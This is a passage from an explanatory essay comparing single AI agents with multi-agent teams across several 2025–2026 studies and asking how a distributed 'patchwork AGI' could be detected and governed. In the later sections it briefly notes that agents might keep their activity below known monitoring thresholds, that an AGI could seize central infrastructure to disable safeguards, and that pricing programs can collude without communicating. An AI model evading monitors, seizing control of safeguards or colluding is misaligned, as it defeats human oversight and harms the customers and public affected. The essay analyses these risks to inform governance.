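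*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) combines shared errors, imperfect messages and limited reading capacity in one theory. A coordinator with room for 100,000 tokens can read at most 100 reports of 1,000 tokens each, so a larger team needs layers of coordinators. Each layer can make a weak signal stronger or weaker.

Agents that are each right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions can do better by voting in groups of three. If their errors are independent and every vote arrives intact, the majority in each group is right 57.5% of the time, and a majority of three such majorities is right 61% of the time. Further layers raise the figure towards 100%. But if one vote in five is reversed at each layer, the first majority is right only 54.5% of the time and the next one 54%, and further layers bring accuracy closer to 50%, however many agents there are.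 With groups of three, voting avoids this decline towards chance only if fewer than one vote in six is reversed, and the limit is lower if the agents share errors.

Even a team on the right side of that line may not outperform one agent with the same budget. In the theory, it does so only if accuracy above chance grows faster when the budget is spent on more agents than when it is spent on giving one agent more time. Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that obeyed the theory's assumptions, so their work is a good guide to what experimenters should measure, but we can't tell from it which side of the line real teams are on.

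### Finance reports and Minecraft recipes

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on tasks that require many steps and the use of tools. (The lead author is not the Kim who studied the voices in reasoning models.) The first two versions of the paper covered 180 configurations, each a combination of model, benchmark and design. The current version covers 260, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. Prompts and tools were the same for every design:

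- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work without contact, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides up the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with one another.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs agents that can also talk among themselves.

The table gives average success rates for the single agent and for the best and worst kind of team. The changes in brackets are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

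| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
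| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The financial tasks are easy to split among agents. One can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these in turn and often stops too early. The Minecraft tasks can't be split this way. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

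Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, but the results varied enormously. This average isn't very informative, because adding another benchmark like the financial one would have made it positive.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A simple model in *PACE* might explain this threshold. Suppose a round of discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. If the agents start with 50% of their answers right, they gain 5 percentage points. If they start with 80% right, they lose 4 points, because there are few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil.

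The exact figure of 45% is less secure. It comes from a term in the statistical model that was no longer clearly significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for results from the same benchmark being related. The office tasks are an exception, since the single agent scored well above 45% and decentralised teams still did slightly better. But the threshold gave the right prediction in 94% of cases on the two benchmarks they added later, so the general tendency is probably real.

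They report that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong results. Single agents failed 53% of the tasks, centralised teams 54%, and independent teams 63%. The comparison between the two kinds of team still supports having someone check the work, but the benefit is far smaller than the multipliers suggest.

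### One long train of thought

The second study, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), is less favourable to teams. Tran and Kiela tested four models from three families on questions that require a chain of facts, such as where the architect of the building in which a certain treaty was signed went to school. They limited the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model produces while reasoning towards its answer. A single agent got the whole allowance. In a sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, each worker had a share of the allowance and passed its result to the next, and a final agent wrote the answer. In a debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other.

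| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams clearly won only with 100 tokens, which is too few for either a team or a single agent to reason properly. With more tokens, the single agent was either the best system or too close to the best to tell apart. At least for debate, it is more accurate to say that the single agent matched the teams than that it beat them. With the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the largest token allowance, several kinds of team were slightly ahead of the single agent.

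The allowance was also a maximum that no system had to use in full. In one comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent but got fewer answers right. The team explored more possibilities but often drifted from the question.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Call the correct answer Y, everything the single agent can see C, and the messages that team members pass on M. The messages are made from C, so according to a theorem called the data processing inequality:

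I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the proof is that anyone who can find the answer from a summary could also find it from the full file, by first writing the same summary. So the full file can't be worse than the summary, as long as the reader makes perfect use of it.

Real models can miss information in the text they are given. Similarly, a detective with a 500-page file may overlook an alibi that a colleague's one-page summary might put in the first line. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text given to one model, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team clearly won. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences, both got worse and the single agent stayed ahead.

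*PACE* points out a second limitation of the argument, which addresses how much information is available but not the work of using it. The axioms of geometry already contain all the information in its theorems, yet people needed centuries to prove them. Discussion might be a good way for a model to do that work even if it adds no information, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### What "equal budget" leaves out

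Kim and colleagues found some large gains for teams, while Tran and Kiela found almost none. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, one reason is that the two studies used different limits to make teams and single agents comparable. Tran and Kiela limited thinking tokens, and Kim and colleagues limited iterations, the rounds in which an agent reasons and acts. Kim and colleagues also describe their token budgets as matched, but their teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

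*PACE* lists six resources that can be held equal when comparing one agent with several: thinking tokens, total tokens (including those read), money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of tools. Holding one equal can leave large differences in another. If three agents each read a 10,000-token report and then think for 1,000 tokens, together they think as much as one agent that reads the same report and thinks for 3,000. But they read three times as much, and they may cost far more, though they may also finish sooner.

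The tasks differed as well. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, all the agents had the same question and no tools, so a second agent couldn't find out anything new. In the financial tasks, each agent could search for documents that the others hadn't seen.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies with 516 team configurations. Where the data allowed both comparisons, 123 teams beat a single agent that answered once, but 53 of them were no longer ahead when the single agent could answer several times and combine the results. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that combined several answers or had a matched budget.

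That average doesn't settle the question. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, and the analysis leaves out the large gain Kim and colleagues found in finance because it includes only their programming and command-line results. The one study with a positive average, of 2 points, compared methods at roughly similar cost but didn't match the cost on each task. The analysis is better evidence that many published gains came from extra attempts than that teams are worse in general.

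### Agents that each know something different

The information argument does not apply when no single agent has all the evidence. A group can then know more than any of its members if the members share what they know.

*PACE* includes a test that compares five agents with one, based on a design that psychologists use with people. The five agents had to choose one of four candidates. The evidence they all shared favoured the wrong candidate, but each also had private clues, and all the clues together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time after a debate, compared with 1% when they voted without discussion, which cost nearly the same. Picking at random would be right 25% of the time. All five agents mentioned all of their private clues in only 6% of cases.

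This experiment used one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and better models may share information more reliably. But the problem isn't limited to small models. *PACE* also cites HiddenBench, a test of 15 models in which groups were right 30.1% of the time when the information was divided among their members, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all of it.

### Two million agents on Moltbook

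All these teams were small. Researchers were able to study a much larger group on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents can post there, although people own them and can tell them what to do. More than two million agents had joined by the time Li and colleagues tested whether a group this large would become collectively intelligent by itself.

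They planted agents that looked like ordinary members and posted tasks at three levels. The hardest were expert questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. The middle level required combining information from several contributors, and the easiest required little more than continuing a count. The crowd did far worse on the hard questions than leading models working alone. On the other two levels, most posts got no reply, even those that only asked for the next number. When agents did reply to the middle-level tasks, they often combined the information correctly, so their main failing was that they rarely took part.

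Other studies found the same lack of conversation. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93.5% of posts received no replies, though this figure probably describes comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first days, found that 94.6% of posts got at least one comment but only 6.5% of comments got a reply. Lu and colleagues use the same 6.5% as their "reply rate" later in their paper. Posts did get less attention as the site grew, from an average of 7.7 direct replies for early posts to about 1.3 comments per post in the dataset of Lu and colleagues.

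The agents rarely answered one another's comments. In *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), only about 1 thread in 17,000 reached five levels of replies. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post, and that a typical comment shared only 3.2% of its vocabulary with the post it answered. In the larger dataset of *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), more than half of the 11.25 million comments were on 0.16% of the posts, and these were mostly short, formulaic replies from a few bots.

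It isn't clear how many independent agents there were. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found signs of coordination in 13.7% of the accounts. For example, one message appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. Activity rose and fell with business hours in Europe and North America, which suggests that people were running many of the agents directly.

Lu and colleagues blame the pattern of contacts. A few popular accounts attract comments from agents that never talk to one another, so the agents form an audience rather than a group. They argue that more capable agents wouldn't change this, because their measure of group structure came out the same for 22 different models in a controlled experiment. But the experimenters had fixed who talked to whom, so the measure could hardly have come out differently. The models' behavior within that structure did vary. Under identical conditions,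 almost none of the agents adopted a proposed norm with one model, and almost all did with another. The experiment also measured how norms spread, not how well agents solved problems. The structure may well matter, but this evidence doesn't rule out that the choice of model matters too.

### What this means for the patchwork hypothesis

Moltbook is a good counterexample to the idea that connecting enough agents automatically makes them intelligent as a group. Few supporters of the patchwork hypothesis need that idea, since they expect protocols, coordinators and payment for useful work. Moltbook's agents had no common task and no reason to help a stranger count. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no real AI society exists yet. They think one would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population whose members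 influence one another over time.

The losses on sequential tasks are also less damaging than they look, because a well-designed network would give a Minecraft recipe to one agent and a merger to four. Kim and colleagues could predict the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, so choosing well seems possible. But when a network gives a task to one agent, it does no better than that agent would alone, and so far the large gains from teamwork come mainly from one kind of task.

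If the 45% ceiling holds, adding agents will stop helping on more tasks as models improve. Performance on harder tasks will remain below the ceiling, so teams could keep an advantage at the limit of what AI can do.

The experiments with divided information raise the most doubt about the hypothesis, because a patchwork depends on each member contributing what the others lack. Studies of mixed teams also give it little support. Kim and colleagues tested 13 combinations of different models on web research. With a coordinator, the mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams using only the stronger model. Without one, they did 2 points better. But these teams combined general-purpose models of differing quality, whereas a patchwork would combine specialists.

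None of these studies can show what future agents will do. Kim and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, and their main experiments used at most four agents. The average budget was 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, or a few pages of text, so even a short discussion between agents uses up a large share of it. Future models may also learn to work in teams during training, whereas the agents in these experiments were mostly just told to play a role.

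Comparisons that give one agent and a team equal computation also leave out a large team's clearest advantage, speed. About 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. If all of them had worked the whole time, one agent running at the same speed would have needed about a century to do the same computation. The team's speed doesn't prove that the agents' messages helped, because 10,000 agents working separately could have been just as fast. To find out, OpenAI would have to give a second group of the same size the same problem and the same 88 hours, but no way to communicate.

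## How would anyone recognise an AGI spread across many systems?

OpenAI could run that comparison because it started and controlled all 10,000 agents. If a network grew as thousands of businesses connected their agents, no single company would control it all. If general intelligence first appeared in such a network, as the patchwork hypothesis predicts, people might not notice.

### No release date and nothing to test

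GPT-6 Astra had a release date, a developer and a name, so people who disagreed about whether it was AGI knew which system to test. A patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, according to Tomašev and colleagues. The network could gain skills slowly, with agents learning to handle customs forms one year and to negotiate freight prices the next. Even if a better method of assigning tasks suddenly made the network general, the only new product would be scheduling software. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in this form as a "state of affairs", and like Britain's industrialisation, it would be hard to date to a single day.

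Perhaps nobody could see the whole network either. Suppose a shoe shop's agent orders stock from a supplier's agent, which books a lorry through a haulier's agent. Each company has a record of its own part and may treat it as confidential. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many people and organisations control the agents, there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole network. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the same problem among the risks of letting agents work across company boundaries.

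### Signs to look for, and false alarms

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for group abilities, such as routinely solving tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They don't say how many kinds are enough, so an observer would still have to choose a definition of AGI.

To measure this, a tester would need to compare the group with each member, giving all of them the same budget and tools. Otherwise, a group could be mistaken for an AGI just because it makes more attempts. If each of 20 agents independently solves a problem 5% of the time, at least one will solve it 64% of the time. Finding the right group to test is also hard, since 20 agents can form more than a million groups.

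A tester could avoid that search by planting tasks in a live network and checking the responses, as Li and colleagues did on Moltbook. But a poor result is hard to interpret, because agents that ignore a stranger's puzzle might solve it if someone paid them.

Another sign would be that the best groups can complete increasingly difficult tasks. Testers could express difficulty as the time a human expert needs, as METR does for single models. But a group can also improve just because its members have. Suppose the best single agent can do four-hour tasks and the best group eight-hour ones, and a year later the figures are 12 and 24 hours. The group's limit has tripled, but it is still twice the single agent's.

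A rise in the group's performance would be stronger evidence if its members hadn't changed. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that an operator can push a population of agents over a threshold just by improving how they exchange messages, and that tests of individual agents would not detect the change. The model also implies that very weak agents can't cross the threshold however well someone coordinates them. If that holds for real agents, tests of individuals could at least show which networks are too weak to cross it.

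Tomašev and colleagues would also have investigators map which agents exchange messages and look for "intelligence cores", groups that communicate heavily and stay together. Lu and colleagues' emphasis on the pattern of contacts gives this approach some support. But agents can exchange many worthless messages, as the bots' formulaic replies on Moltbook showed.

A map of messages could also miss a capable group. A hundred copies of a model that share a handbook may rarely contact one another. Owners also copy, delete and restart agents, so a team that has worked together for months may look like a new one. Agents might also learn to keep their activity just below a known threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to keep some thresholds secret and to track both how capable groups are and how fast they improve.

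An ordinary company could show all three signs. An insurer with 500 employees routinely does work in law, medicine, mathematics and negotiation that no employee or program could do alone. Better software lets it take on harder cases. Its pricing, fraud and payment programs have exchanged thousands of messages an hour for years. Yet nobody would call the insurer an AGI, because its employees supply the general intelligence. The signs are therefore weak evidence of an AGI until someone has worked out what the people contribute.

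### When people work for the network

Tomašev and colleagues accept that including people in the group could make the idea trivial, since a group with a capable person in it can already do whatever that person can. They say the group can still be a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the AI agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people only carry out narrow specialist or physical tasks.

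A shop in San Francisco is a good test of this rule. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how the two divided the decisions:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To open a shop and make a profit | Andon Labs |
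| Brand, stock, prices and opening hours | Luna |
| Whom to hire | Luna |
| To employ the staff formally, with guaranteed pay | Andon Labs |
| Attendance policy | Luna |
| To dismiss a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts | Luna recommended it; Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy, and recommended the dismissal only after the lab told it to search its memory for the rules. Two months earlier, the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson had said that its businesses had no human "decision-makers" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). That was not quite true of the dismissal, because the lab had prompted it.

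Read strictly, the rule excludes the shop because people chose its overall goal. But a single model doesn't stop being an AGI because a customer tells it what to do, so the strict reading seems too demanding for a group. A more sensible test is who turns a broad goal into specific plans. Luna did most of that, so the shop comes close to meeting the rule. The rule only determines whether a group's human members disqualify it, though. The shop still isn't an AGI, because a group must also be generally intelligent, and running one unprofitable shop is weak evidence of that.

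The word "narrow" is harder to apply. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona instructs staff through the messaging service Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes failed to order bread in time. When the bread didn't come, the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Their official task was to serve customers, but they also had to use common sense to correct their manager's mistakes.

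Researchers could measure this hidden contribution by asking some staff to follow the messages exactly and do nothing more. If the café soon stopped working, its general intelligence came partly from the baristas. Even then, the researchers couldn't just subtract the human part and credit the rest to the AI. According to earlier research quoted in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), nobody can deduce how a mixed network will behave from the people or the machines alone. For example, a barista who knows that Mona forgets things may check the bread every evening, which would be unnecessary with a more reliable manager.

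### Harm without a clear author

Most safety methods assume a single powerful AI that its developer can test, correct and restrict before release. Tests of a single system can miss harm that arises from interactions between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents tend to treat requests from other agents as already approved. One agent might ask for a customer's address to arrange a delivery, and a second might pass it to a third that publishes delivery records. Each agent does its job correctly, but none checks whether the customer wanted the overall result.

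Markets have already shown how programs can cause harm together. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another. These programs were far simpler than today's agents. The paper also cites research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. If four cafés used such programs, their customers would pay too much even though no owner had asked for high prices, and a check of any one program might find nothing wrong.

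Existing law works better when one company is clearly in charge. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the EU's AI Act regulates both the model and the agent. The model's provider has one set of duties, while the agent's provider and the organisation that uses it have others. In Stockholm, Google supplied the model, and Andon Labs ran the agent. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs' café agent screened job applicants, which Nannini and colleagues list as a high-risk use. A rejected applicant would therefore know which companies to ask.

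An AGI spread across many systems would fit the law less well than a single system would. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes that systems have clear boundaries, their risks stay fairly stable, and everyone involved has a definite role. A network whose members change every day could violate all three.

Some rules do look beyond the model. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) praises those that share responsibility for an action along the chain from the AI's provider to the organisation using it and the person overseeing it. It argues that the chain should go back further, to the many people whose decisions shaped the model's judgment. But the four cafés' programs don't form a chain. Each reacts to the other three, so there is no obvious place to start tracing responsibility.

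Tomašev and colleagues think the problem is solvable because company law already deals with a similar one. When employees cause harm together, the firm can be liable as a single legal person. However, a firm has a registered name and assets, while a cluster of agents with different owners may have neither. They therefore want every agent to have an identity linked to a legal owner, and some agents to put up a deposit that they lose if they cause harm. A court could then identify who owned the four pricing programs, but it still wouldn't know how to divide the blame. Insurance could compensate the customers in the meantime.

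### Safeguards for groups

These proposals are part of a four-layer scheme. Rules for the markets where agents trade would discourage harmful behaviour and keep those markets partly separate from the rest of the economy. Every agent would have to meet basic safety standards. Human overseers, helped by software, would monitor the whole network. Outside regulation would cover matters such as liability and international standards.

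Each layer is meant to catch what the others miss. If each missed one dangerous event in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But the failures might be related. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people, or the AGI itself, could take control of the central infrastructure and disable several safeguards at once. Separation also makes agents less useful, because they are useful largely through their effects on the outside world, as with Luna, which couldn't run a shop without its company card.

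Evans and colleagues propose "institutional alignment", which means controlling AI through roles and rules as well as training. Today, developers usually correct a model using people's feedback. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it can't scale to billions of agents. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. AI systems could have similar roles and check one another. For example, a labour ministry's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

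Pierucci and colleagues developed a more concrete version in *Institutional AI* (2026). They would put the rules in a public record outside the agents, listing states such as "fined" or "suspended" and the permitted moves between them. Separate software would enforce the rules and log every change. The rules would apply even to an agent that hadn't absorbed them in training.

Institutions depend on their members more than the courtroom example suggests, since a bribed judge can make even a well-designed court fail. A fine deters only an agent or owner with something to lose. If the ministry's auditor runs on the same model as the hiring software, it may overlook the same kind of discrimination.

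### Would testing the strongest models be enough?

A regulator with a small staff might start by testing the models that agents run on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that most relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 17 of 20 case studies used closed models, which developers don't release for download. If most agents run on a few models, testing those models would cover most members of any network. This would work especially well for the kind of group described in *AGIs as collectives*, where testing one member would reveal the AGI because the members are much alike and each is generally intelligent.

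*Measuring Agents in Production* also found that 59% of the deployed agents in its survey coordinated more than one model, so testing each model separately would miss what the models could do together. Developers could catch some of this by testing each new model in groups as well as alone. They couldn't test it with coordination software that nobody had written yet, so some monitoring after release would still be necessary. Companies that run the models on their own servers are well placed to do this because they can see activity from many customers, but they can't see what happens with models that people download and run themselves.

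Tomašev and colleagues want both kinds of protection, and their case for monitoring groups doesn't depend on the patchwork hypothesis. If a single system becomes an AGI first, people will probably connect many copies of it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that such groups, including fully automated corporations, could become superintelligent even if no member was. A regulator who correctly identified the first AGI by testing one model could still miss a superintelligent group.
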